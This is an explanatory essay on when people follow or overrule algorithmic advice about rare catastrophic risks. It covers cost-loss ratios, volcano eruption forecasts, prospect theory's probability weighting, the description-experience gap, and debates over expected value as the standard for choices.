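# Human reliance on algorithmic advice about low-probability catastrophic choices

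## The choice, the advice and the arithmetic that connects them

Some decisions carry a small probability of a very large loss. A family may have to decide whether to leave home before a hurricane that will probably miss them, or a hospital may have to decide whether to operate on a growth that is probably harmless. People often make such choices with a decision aid, which here means any automated system that gives a recommendation, a warning or a probability before a decision, such as a weather model, a medical classifier or a chatbot. Researchers who study reliance examine when people follow these systems, when they overrule them, and whether they would have done better by doing the opposite. The last question is hard to answer for rare disasters, because it can take decades for outcomes to distinguish good advice from bad.

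### Two choices on one volcano

Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, used to receive about 70 visitors a day. On 9 December 2019 it erupted and killed 22 people. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applied a machine-learning model to the volcano's past seismic records. The model uses the previous 96 hours of ground shaking to produce a score between 0 and 1 for an eruption in the next 48 hours. Officials did not have the model in 2019, but suppose they had, and the score rose one morning in the tourist season.

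An official who controls access can close the island for a few days as a precaution against an eruption. Closing costs money for certain, mostly in lost tourism, and on most occasions no eruption will follow. A tourist with a seat on the morning boat is deciding whether to go ashore, which she would enjoy but which carries a small chance of death.

An official who does nothing leaves people exposed, whereas a tourist who does nothing stays safe and comes to harm only by going ahead, perhaps because an app rated the trip as fine. A tourist can therefore go wrong by following the system's recommendation, while an official goes wrong by disbelieving a warning or never getting one. LeClerc (2014), in the psychology dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, makes a related distinction between choices in which every outcome is a cost or a loss and "mixed gambles", in which a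 person may gain or lose. His example of a mixed gamble is a farmer who picks a crop before knowing how much rain will fall.

### Expected value and the cost-loss ratio

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 10 chance of losing 600, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus 60. To apply this to a precaution, write C for what the precaution costs, L for the loss it prevents, and p for the probability of that loss if nobody acts:

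- With the precaution, the expected cost is C.
- Without it, the expected cost is p × L.
- The precaution is the better choice when p × L > C, that is, when p > C / L.

The fraction C / L is the cost-loss ratio. When the probability of loss is higher than this ratio, taking the precaution has the better expected value. Meteorologists have used this model for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922, while *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits it to Thompson in 1952.

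The derivation assumes that the precaution costs the same whether or not the disaster comes, and that it prevents the entire loss. If it prevented only half the loss, the threshold would double. Cost and loss must also be in the same unit, which is simple for salt and fines but much harder for deaths. Finally, the derivation assumes that the person wants the lowest average cost over many such decisions, an aim that philosophers and economists dispute when the loss is catastrophic.

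The arithmetic for the tourist's choice is slightly different. If the option brings a gain G with probability 1 − p and a loss L with probability p, its expected value is positive when (1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L). When L is enormous compared with G, this threshold is almost exactly G / L. Here G is the pleasure she would give up by declining, which corresponds to the official's cost.

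LeClerc used a task in which the player manages a town's roads in winter. Salting the roads costs $1,000 a night. Leaving them unsalted costs nothing unless the temperature falls to freezing, when the manager pays a $6,000 penalty. The cost-loss ratio is 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7%, so the manager should salt when the chance of freezing, in whole percentages, is 17% or higher. At a 20% chance, not salting has an expected cost of $1,200, so salting is the better choice. At 10%, the expected cost is $600 and the manager should not salt.

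If the precaution still costs $1,000 but the loss rises to $10 million, the break-even probability is 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Most people would round a chance like that down to zero in conversation. At 1 in 1,000, which still sounds negligible, the expected loss is $10,000, ten times the cost of the precaution.

### Why correct advice looks wasted

A false alarm is a warning, or advice to take a precaution, that no disaster follows. A miss is a disaster for which the system gave no warning. Despite their names, both often happen without any malfunction. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates this with Aesop's shepherd boy. It puts the cost of the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10) and the value of the threatened sheep at $600 (three at $200 each). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf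 is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings may then be false alarms.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Act from | Precautions at exactly that probability that no disaster follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers answer the boy | $60 | $600 | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| Manager salts the roads | $1,000 | $6,000 | 16.7% | 5 in 6 |
| Same spending, catastrophic loss | $1,000 | $10 million | 0.01% | 9,999 in 10,000 |

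The last column gives the maximum share of false alarms, since some warnings come when the probability is well above the threshold. If the boy's forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only 45% of his warnings would prove false by Roulston and Smith's formula. But forecasts of rare disasters bunch near zero, so most warnings come at probabilities not far above the threshold, and the share of false alarms stays close to the maximum.

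Suppose a plant manager has a perfectly calibrated system, one whose stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Once a month for forty years, it shows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million accident and advises him to spend $1,000 to prevent it. Each recommendation is right, because the expected loss is $10,000, ten times the cost of prevention. Following all 480 recommendations costs him $480,000. There is about a 62% chance that no accident would have happened in those forty years anyway, in which case the spending prevented nothing.

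Correct advice can also look disastrous. If the probability is 1 in 20,000, keeping the $1,000 is the better choice by the same arithmetic, but the accident will still happen in about one of every 20,000 such cases. When it does, the miss counts against the system even though its advice was sound.

Ontake, a Japanese volcano with public hiking trails, erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people. Ardid and colleagues retrospectively ran their model on the volcano's records for 2013 and 2014. It caught the eruption and gave 40 false alarms, and they estimate that acting on it would have cut losses by about 90%. One eruption is thin evidence for how the model would do on the next, and the estimate assumes that hikers and officials would have kept respecting closures despite the repeated false alarms.

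### What a recommendation contains

The same forecast can reach a person in several forms. Suppose tonight's chance of frost is 20%. In one version of LeClerc's task, the manager sees the expected low temperature and a bare recommendation, "Salting is recommended under these circumstances", with no probability or reasons. An alarm would be a light that comes on when the chance of frost is at least 17%, and the manager would have to decide what it means when the light is off. The UK Met Office's severe weather warnings are a graded alarm, with four colours from green to red and advice ranging from "no severe weather" to "take action". Another option is to give the manager the probability and let him weigh it against his own costs. Or he could get a recommendation with reasons: salt tonight, because the chance of frost is 20% and, with a $6,000 penalty, salting pays from 17%. People can wrongly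 follow any of these forms of advice (automation bias) or wrongly reject them (algorithm aversion).

A bare recommendation to act means that p is greater than C / L. It combines an estimate of how likely the disaster is with a judgment of how bad it would be, and the user cannot see the two separately. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) applies the general rule from established decision theory to hazard warnings with any number of levels. Under this rule, the best warning depends only on the probabilities and on a table of losses, one for each combination of warning and weather.

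Whakaari shows how much advice can depend on the second ingredient, in this case the value placed on a life. Ardid and colleagues assume that closing the island for a false alarm costs $500,000, and they cite benchmarks of $2.7 million per life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. If an eruption would kill 22 people, the loss from deaths alone is about $59 million on the New Zealand figure and $275 million on the American one. Closing is therefore worthwhile once the probability of an eruption reaches 0.84% on the first figure or 0.18% on the second. At a probability of 0.5%, the island stays open under New Zealand's valuation and closes under the American one, even though the estimated risk is the same. Whoever built the system had to choose a value, and a user who sees only "Close" on the screen cannot tell which one they chose.

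A tour operator who reads "Close" might think the estimated probability of an eruption is too high, because she has watched the vents all week and seen nothing unusual. Or she might accept the probability but disagree with the cost assigned to the closure, which businesses like hers would mostly bear, while the deaths would be mainly among visitors and staff. More seismic data could settle only the first objection. If the advice is just the word "Close", she may not know which objection she has.

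People who issue warnings also have losses of their own, which can shape the warnings they give. Economou and colleagues wrote two hypothetical loss tables for heavy rain in Devon, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. Both tables assign a loss of 100 to the lowest warning when the worst rain arrives. A red warning before a nearly dry day has a loss of 25 in the public's table and 70 in the forecaster's. With the same forecasts, the public's table produces red warnings for the three highest of eight forecast categories, while the forecaster's table never produces one. The loss figures are invented, so the size of the gap means little. However, the Met Office's own automated tool, which isn't based on an explicit loss table, gave warnings much closer to those from the forecaster's table. It issued a single red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

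Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should give probabilities and leave the decision to users, because a yes-or-no warning assumes the same cost-loss ratio for everyone. Weather models give some idea of which users such a warning serves poorly. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast, which can only give a yes or no, with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. For unusually warm days, one day ahead, the single forecast has value only for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble has value from 0.01 to 0.71. Users with ratios between 0.01 and 0.06, whose precautions cost little compared with their possible losses, therefore benefit from the ensemble but not from the single forecast.

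### What changes when the disaster is rare

Someone who follows a navigation app learns within a week or two whether its routes are any good, but someone who follows advice about catastrophes gets almost no such feedback. Ardid and colleagues had five eruptions to work with at Whakaari over a decade, and most volcanoes have too few records to show a reliable pattern. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, their simulated precautions cost more than doing nothing because no serious eruption occurred during the years they studied. They warn against mistaking such a quiet period for safety, since the risk was present throughout.

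The same problem arises with human advisers. According to News Wire's *Review finds the Mount Maunganui landslide that killed six was preventable* (2026), consultants identified the danger from a slope above a New Zealand campground as early as 1999 and repeated the warning in 2005, 2006, 2023 and 2025. Tauranga City Council carried out none of the recommendations, and the slope collapsed in January 2026. The deaths alone can't establish how often such advice is worth following, because slopes that drew similar warnings but held rarely get an inquiry.

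The loss may also be permanent. A road manager who gambles on a mild night and pays the $6,000 can make it up over the winter, as his gains and losses average out over many nights. Later good outcomes can't make up for the deaths on Whakaari. Officials who close the island for a week, however, can reopen it the week after.

The arithmetic above assumes that p is known, but it rarely is when the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, tested AI weather models across a wide range of cost-loss ratios. For extreme rain and wind, the models added little, if anything, to the long-run climate record at ratios below 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the ratio in the $10 million example.

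A model's score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability. At Whakaari, Ardid and colleagues got the best value from one model by acting at scores above 0.89, and from another by acting above 0.62. The costs were the same, so if both scores were calibrated probabilities, the two thresholds should match, allowing for noise from a sample of only five eruptions. An official who read a score of 0.6 from the first model as a 60% chance of eruption would close the island at any plausible cost-loss ratio, but under that model's best threshold it would stay open.

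Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate, as Economou and colleagues found in their rainfall data. On one October day in 2013, none of the 51 runs in the ensemble produced more than 25 millimetres of rain in twelve hours. Taken literally, that gives heavier rain a probability of zero. Because they thought no amount of rain was impossible, they added one to the count in each of the eight rainfall categories, which raises a zero to about 1.7%. The change makes no difference to the road manager, because both figures are far below the 17% threshold. But for someone deciding whether to spend $1,000 to protect against a $10 million loss, the spending is unjustified at zero and easily justified at 1.7%, which is 170 times the threshold. It is impossible to tell from the 51 runs which figure is closer to the truth.

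## How people weigh small probabilities

Suppose a system correctly tells the plant manager that this month's chance of a $10 million accident is 1 in 1,000. He may still choose as if the chance were 1 in 100, or as if it were zero. Psychologists call this probability weighting, the tendency to choose as if a probability were larger or smaller than it is. People can do this even when they know the exact probability. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory gambles for small sums. Some of these gambles involve rare events, but none involves catastrophic losses or advice to the participants.

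### The weighting function

The standard account is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 and later revised. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, feel losses more strongly than gains, and multiply each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students. Each student compared a gamble, such as a 5% chance of losing $100, with a list of sure amounts, choosing between the gamble and each amount. Where the student switched showed what the gamble was worth to them.

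Their formula for the weight of a loss with probability p is:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

The parameter δ sets how much the weights differ from the probabilities. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains, which follow the same formula. For a 1% chance of loss, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a weight of 0.0397, so someone with the median δ for losses chooses as if the 1% chance were about 4%.

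| Probability of loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that the felt size of a loss grows a little more slowly than the loss itself (as its 0.88th power). Given this estimate and their probability weights, a person facing a 1% chance of losing $10,000, which has an expected cost of $100, would pay at most about $255 to be rid of the risk. People with these weights will buy insurance at well above its expected value, as insurers need them to.

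For gambles, the prediction depends on whether the rare outcome is good or bad. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, almost three times its expected value, which helps explain why lotteries sell. The tourist at Whakaari instead faces a likely small gain and a small chance of a large loss. In the estimates, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and its small probability also gets extra weight. If the chance of the loss is 1%, expected value favours going as long as the loss is less than 99 times the gain. Someone who matched the median estimates would refuse if the loss were more than about 14 times the gain.

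The students' choices fitted this pattern well at moderate probabilities. When the probability of a loss was 10% or less, 80% of choices were risk averse, meaning that the student would give up more than the expected loss to avoid the gamble. When it was 50% or more, 87% of choices were risk seeking, with students gambling to avoid a sure loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed both tendencies for losses and the reverse for gains.

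The formula is much less reliable at very low probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted well between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them entirely. The fit is rough even at 1%. The median student would pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200 and $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, while the formula gives about $5 and $10. Any number it gives for the plant manager's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is an extrapolation.

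People seem to overweight small probabilities even when the stakes are high, at least for gains. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

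A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures after it. The family doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated hundreds of children and perhaps never seen a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to suggest that the two may disagree about the vaccine because they learned about the risk in different ways.

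They tested the idea in 2004 with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read a description of each option that listed every outcome and its probability. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each press drew one outcome from the option behind that button. These students could sample for free, as often as they liked, before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems below. A rare event "favours" an option if giving the event more weight makes that option more attractive.

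| Options (points) | Rare event | Chose the option it favours, after reading | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 with 80% chance, or 3 for sure | Winning nothing (20%) | 64% | 12% |
| Win 4 with 20% chance, or 3 with 25% | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or 32 with 10% chance | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or 4 with 80% chance | Losing nothing (20%) | 72% | 44% |
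| Win 32 with 10% chance, or 3 for sure | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 with 2.5% chance, or 3 with 25% | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

On average, 63% of those who read a description of the problem chose the option that turns out better if the rare event happens, compared with 27% of those who learned about it by sampling. The third problem is a small version of the official's choice, between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most readers accepted the sure loss, which has a slightly better expected value, while most samplers took the risk. This pattern is called the description-experience gap. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience.

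A point was worth two cents, so the worst possible loss was 64 cents. The rarest event had a probability of 2.5%, 250 times the plant manager's threshold.

### Is it only that people miss the rare event?

Students in the sampling group pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem. With so few draws, many never saw the rare event. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Across the six problems, 78% of samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. If that is the whole explanation, the students weighted what they saw in the usual way but had seen an unrepresentative sample.

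Fox and Hadar argued for this view in 2006. They reanalysed the same data, replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies that each student had actually seen, and found that ordinary prospect theory predicted 69% of the choices. One way to test their explanation is to make people sample more. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, ran the six problems again with three groups of samplers:

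- With small payments, people drew a median of 11 times and missed the rare event entirely in half of the cases. Their choices differed from those of readers by an average of 27 percentage points.
- With payments ten times as large, they drew 33 times, missed the event in a quarter of cases, and differed by 13 points.
- When the program made them draw 100 times, they missed it in a tenth of cases and still differed by 17 points.

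Larger samples closed about half of the gap, and tripling them did not close it further. People in the two larger-sample groups also slightly overestimated how often the rare event had come up, which should have made them more cautious about rare losses.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tried to eliminate sampling error. In their first experiment, each option was a box of 100 balls, and participants drew every ball before choosing. One box offered a small chance of a large prize, such as a 10% chance of $40. The other offered a smaller but likely prize, adjusted for each person to make the two options equally attractive. Of the people who read the odds, 56% chose the small chance of the large prize, compared with 38% of those who had emptied both boxes. Barron and Ursino acknowledge that they used described odds to make the options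 equally attractive, so the match may not hold for someone who learns the odds by drawing balls.

The results of their second experiment are harder to explain in other ways. For 100 rounds, 24 students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is also an average loss of 3 points. They saw the outcomes of both options in every round, and everyone saw the same representative sequence. In the second half, the students also estimated the chance of the large loss. Their average estimate was 27%, which would make the risky option's average loss 5.4 points a round, yet they chose it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the chance of the rare loss but chose as if they underweighted it.

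The most careful attempt to separate the causes gives more support to Fox and Hadar. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) divided 198 people among five versions of one task. One group read the make-up of a deck of cards in percentages. A second turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards while deciding. A third had no record, a fourth had the record but did not know that it covered the whole deck, and a fifth saw only 18 cards. Comparing the groups isolates the effects of format, memory, uncertainty about the odds, and unrepresentative samples. Only samples with too few of the rare cards produced a significant gap on their own. When Cubitt and colleagues fitted weighting functions, people who had seen the whole deck still overweighted rare events, though there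 was some evidence that the other causes together produced a smaller gap.

The experiment had only about 40 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it tested only gains. But its result fits the others if single choices are considered separately from repeated ones. When people make a single choice after sampling, they seem to underweight rare events mainly because those events never appeared in their sample. When people choose repeatedly and see the result each time, they neglect rare losses even after seeing many of them. Camilleri and Newell, whose work Barron and Ursino summarise, also found strong underweighting only in repeated choices.

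The dispute matters less for real disasters, because hardly anyone can collect a large enough sample. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives the chance that k experiences contain no event of probability p as (1 − p)^k. For a 5% event, most people with 13 or fewer experiences will never have seen it. By the same formula, most people with 692 or fewer experiences will never have seen a 1 in 1,000 event, and the plant manager has only 480 months of experience.

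### When a stated probability comes with feedback

Someone who uses a decision aid for years sees the stated probability every time, and also sees what happens afterwards. Users seem to quickly give more weight to the outcomes they have experienced than to the stated probability, and so stop keeping the rare loss in mind.

Erev contrasts two results. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, people read about the options once, and most preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. In a later study, people were told the odds and chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They were almost evenly split before any feedback, but after five rounds with feedback they took the risk 65% of the time.

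Showing people more data can make them underweight rare events even more. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) gave 89 students a screen with two areas of 130 buttons each. Pressing a button in the risky area cost 1 penny, with a 1 in 200 chance of losing 200 instead, while pressing one in the safe area cost 2 pennies, with a 1 in 200 chance of losing 8 instead. The two areas cost about the same on average, and the odds stayed on the screen for all 200 rounds. Every other round, some students also saw a summary of the latest results from all 130 buttons in each area. Others saw the result of one random button from each area.

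The full summaries raised the number of risky choices by 34%, and the single results by 39%. In a smaller version without restrictions on which button to press next, the share of risky choices rose from 52% with no extra information to 77% with the summaries and 81% with single results. Risky choices also increased by 16% to 22% in two further experiments, but these increases were only marginally significant. In one of these experiments, the rare loss was 300 pennies, which made the risky area clearly the worse choice.

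Not having seen a large loss can't explain this, because with 130 buttons and a 1 in 200 chance at each, about 48% of the summaries would include at least one. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people respond to how often an option comes out ahead, and the risky area was cheaper in 199 presses out of 200. They also considered whether people thought a loss was less likely just after one had occurred, but participants took slightly less risk after seeing one. Like the safer area, precautions against rare disasters usually come out behind.

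### Risks small enough to ignore

The results so far are averages or medians, but at very low probabilities there may be no typical person. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to expected value except at 1%, where the insurance was worth 4 cents but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. When they raised the loss to $40 at the same 1%, making the insurance worth 40 cents, bids split the same way, and the split remained after fifty rounds of experience.

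People seem to react to small probabilities in opposite ways even when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers described the probability only vaguely, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

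When some people ignore a small risk and others greatly overweight it, the average describes neither group. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids eight times the expected loss, the average bid is four times the expected loss, and it looks as if everyone moderately overweights the risk. The 4% weight for a 1% chance may also be an average of very different responses.

Some people pay nothing to insure against rare losses, although prospect theory in its usual form predicts that this kind of insurance should be the most attractive. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it considers is that people refuse to protect themselves at all when the probability of a loss is below some threshold. Kunreuther and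 Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest a more rational reason. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, and people may not bother if they expect it to be very small.

That may well be true of homeowners and flood insurance. But it can't be the full explanation, because many people in the large-stakes experiment paid nothing even when they were shown the exact probability. If they ignore probabilities below some threshold, stating the risk over a longer period might raise it above that threshold. For example, a 1% annual chance of a flood is a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, consider this approach promising but leave open whether the effect lasts.

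### Contradictory choices by the same people

Someone could depart from expected value and still be consistent, for example by always disliking risk to the same degree. The common-ratio effect shows that many people are not consistent even in this sense. It uses two choices, and the second is the first with both probabilities divided by four:

- Win 4 points with an 80% chance, or 3 points for sure.
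- Win 4 points with a 20% chance, or 3 points with a 25% chance.

The 4-point option has the higher expected value in both choices (3.2 against 3, and 0.8 against 0.75). A person may reasonably prefer the sure 3 points to an 80% chance of 4 because the fourth point means little to her. But she should then also prefer a 25% chance of 3 points to a 20% chance of 4, because the second choice only divides both probabilities by four.

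In the study by Hau and colleagues, 110 people read both problems. Only 33% chose the 4-point option in the first, while 72% chose it in the second, so at least 39% must have switched. The weighting function accounts for the switch. In the first problem, the sure gain keeps its full weight of 100%, while the 80% chance of a gain drops to 61%. In the second, the weights are 26% and 29%, which are close enough that the larger prize makes the 4-point option more attractive.

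The same feature of the curve affects how people value precautions. With the estimates for losses, reducing the chance of a disaster from 1% to zero lowers its weight by 4 percentage points, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers the weight by only 1 point. Both precautions prevent the same expected loss, but the one that eliminates the risk seems four times as valuable.

Framing is a change in the description of a choice that leaves the outcomes alone. Here is an example built from the median valuations of Tversky and Kahneman's students. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person will end the day without $200:

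- If she already has the $200, she faces a 1% chance of losing it. The median student would pay $3 to remove that risk.
- If the money is still on its way, she has a 99% chance of gaining $200. The median student valued this at $188, and so would give up $12 to make it certain.

The expected loss is $2 in both cases. A person offered the chance to remove the risk for $8 should refuse, but on these figures she refuses only if she thinks of the money as already hers. With $400, the amounts are $14 and $23. The difference is in the same direction, although medians from 25 people are noisy. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that changes of wording led consumers to make hypothetical insurance choices that break basic laws of probability and value.

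### Where people will disagree with an expected-value adviser

From the experiments above, we can predict where people's own choices will conflict with the advice of a system that always recommends the option with the better expected value, though we can't assume a language model does this. The experiments don't show whether people would follow the advice in those cases, and people may also misjudge how accurate the system is.

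A manager who decides from the stated probability will rarely object to a justified precaution, but he will object when the adviser tells him that a precaution isn't worth the money. At a 1 in 20,000 chance of the accident, for example, the adviser would recommend against the $1,000 precaution, but the manager would be willing to pay about $4,200 for it if the weighting formula held at probabilities that low. The tourist would likewise turn down many trips that the adviser rates as worth the risk.

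Years of use should push the manager the other way, because each quiet month makes the $1,000 look wasted. Seeing quiet months at other plants might strengthen that impression. He will probably accept the advice to spend at first and later start to skip it, even though neither the probability nor the quality of the advice has changed.

If managers split as the insurance bidders did, some will treat both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 as zero, and others will find both alarming. The adviser recommends spending the $1,000 at the first probability and keeping it at the second. Managers who treat both risks as zero will agree only with the advice to keep the money, and those alarmed by both will agree only with the advice to spend it. Each group agrees with half of the recommendations, so an overall agreement rate of 50% could come entirely from people who ignore the difference between the two probabilities.

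An adviser can also seem unreliable because its advice is consistent when people's preferences are not. It would recommend the 4-point option in both of the common-ratio problems, but 67% of Hau and colleagues' readers would have rejected that advice in the first problem and 28% in the second. It would advise against paying $8 to protect the $200 under either description, but the median student would agree only when the money was already in hand.

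## Whether expected value is the right standard for a catastrophic option

Suppose the system estimates this month's chance of a $10 million accident at 1 in 20,000 and advises the plant manager against buying a $1,000 precaution, but he buys it anyway. The expected loss was $500, so he paid twice what the protection was worth. That is a mistake only if he should minimize his average loss, a standard that philosophers and economists have debated for three centuries. Their cases are mostly invented and rarely involve an adviser, but whether the standard is right determines which rejections of advice count as errors.

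### What consistency requires

Most decision theorists defend a close relative of expected value called expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and it need not rise in step with money. On this theory, she should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The usual argument starts from four rules for her preferences:

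- Given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she will give up B for a gamble between A and C, as long as the chance of C is small enough.
- If two options give the same result in some event, that event makes no difference to which one she prefers.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys rules like these chooses as if maximising expected utility. The second rule has the best-known defence, which is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap to an option she prefers, and after three swaps will have her original option and three cents less.

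When C is death, the third rule implies that some chance of dying is small enough to accept for a trivial benefit. That seems callous, but people accept such chances whenever they cross a street to buy coffee. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) gives the example of a traffic manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of killing him. He would not object to it, since almost anything he does in traffic is more dangerous.

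The fourth rule is the one that people most often break. In a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, one of 100 tickets determines the prize:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
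| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the risky option in the second. But within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under either option, and the remaining tickets offer the same prizes in both choices. The two preferences therefore can't both maximise expected utility, whatever utilities a person assigns to the three prizes. People's usual preferences in the common-ratio choices are also inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

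Someone who accepts all four rules can pay several times the expected loss for protection without breaking them, because they allow any utilities that fit her preferences. They don't require her to minimise her average loss in dollars. To show that the manager should have kept his $1,000, his adviser also needs a premise about how he values money.

### The long run

A different argument supports using expected money itself as the standard. If a person faces the same choice repeatedly, with independent outcomes, her average result will almost certainly approach the expected value of the option she picks, so over a long enough series the option with the higher expected value will leave her better off.

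The series has to be very long when the loss is rare. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000 a month, the manager's average monthly loss would typically come within 10% of the expected $10,000 only after about 100,000 months, or 8,300 years. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, it would take about 167,000 years. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who rejects expected utility, objects that people live once and briefly, so they can't count on their luck evening out.

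Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* grants that this objection has some force when people choose for their own sake, but argues that it is weaker for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of very many people, whose luck can even out. The same reasoning applies to regulators and insurers. If accidents at different plants are independent, a regulator responsible for a thousand plants gets 100,000 plant-months of experience in a little over eight years. She therefore has a good long-run reason to want every manager to follow expected-value advice, even though each manager has almost no such reason himself.

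A manager who makes a potentially catastrophic choice only once can't justify following the advice by how well it would turn out on average over many such choices. Small gains from his other decisions can't make up for a catastrophic loss either. He may still have other reasons to follow the advice.

### A bet that can end the series

Repeating a bet can make things worse when the bad outcome prevents further bets. Suppose a woman has $1,000 and can stake all her money, as many times as she likes, on a bet with a 99% chance of adding 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Each round multiplies her expected wealth by 0.99 × 1.10, or 1.089, an expected gain of 8.9%.

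| Rounds | Chance she still has money | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $1,089 |
| 10 | 90% | $2,346 |
| 69 | 50% | $359,000 |
| 100 | 37% | $5.0 million |
| 300 | 5% | $128 trillion |

An adviser that maximised a gambler's expected money would advise her to stake everything every time. If she follows the advice for 300 rounds, she has a 95% chance of ending up with nothing. The average is enormous only because of the few cases in which she never loses. The argument that her wealth will approach the expected figure in the long run fails here, because it almost certainly reaches zero as the rounds continue.

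She can do much better by staking only part of her wealth. If she stakes 89% each round and loses once in 100 rounds, the average number of losses, she finishes with about $510,000. Staking 89% maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, a common utility function, so she can turn down the all-or-nothing bet and still maximise expected utility.

A person cannot risk only part of her life. If a tourist takes repeated trips that each carry a 1% chance of death, she will more likely than not be dead by the 69th. For choices like this, the relevant probability is her chance of dying over all the trips she intends to take.

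### How much a concave utility function explains

If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility function is concave. With logarithmic utility, for example, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. A person with this utility function and $100,000 should pay $1,000 to prevent a loss once its probability reaches the following levels:

| Possible loss | Threshold for expected money | Threshold for logarithmic utility |
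|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| $50,000 | 2% | 1.5% |
| $90,000 | 1.1% | 0.44% |
| $99,000 | 1.0% | 0.22% |

The two standards nearly agree when the possible loss is a tenth of her wealth. When it is 99%, she should act at less than a quarter of the probability that expected dollar value would require. If the probability is 0.5%, she would be right to ignore advice against spending the money that is based only on expected dollar value.

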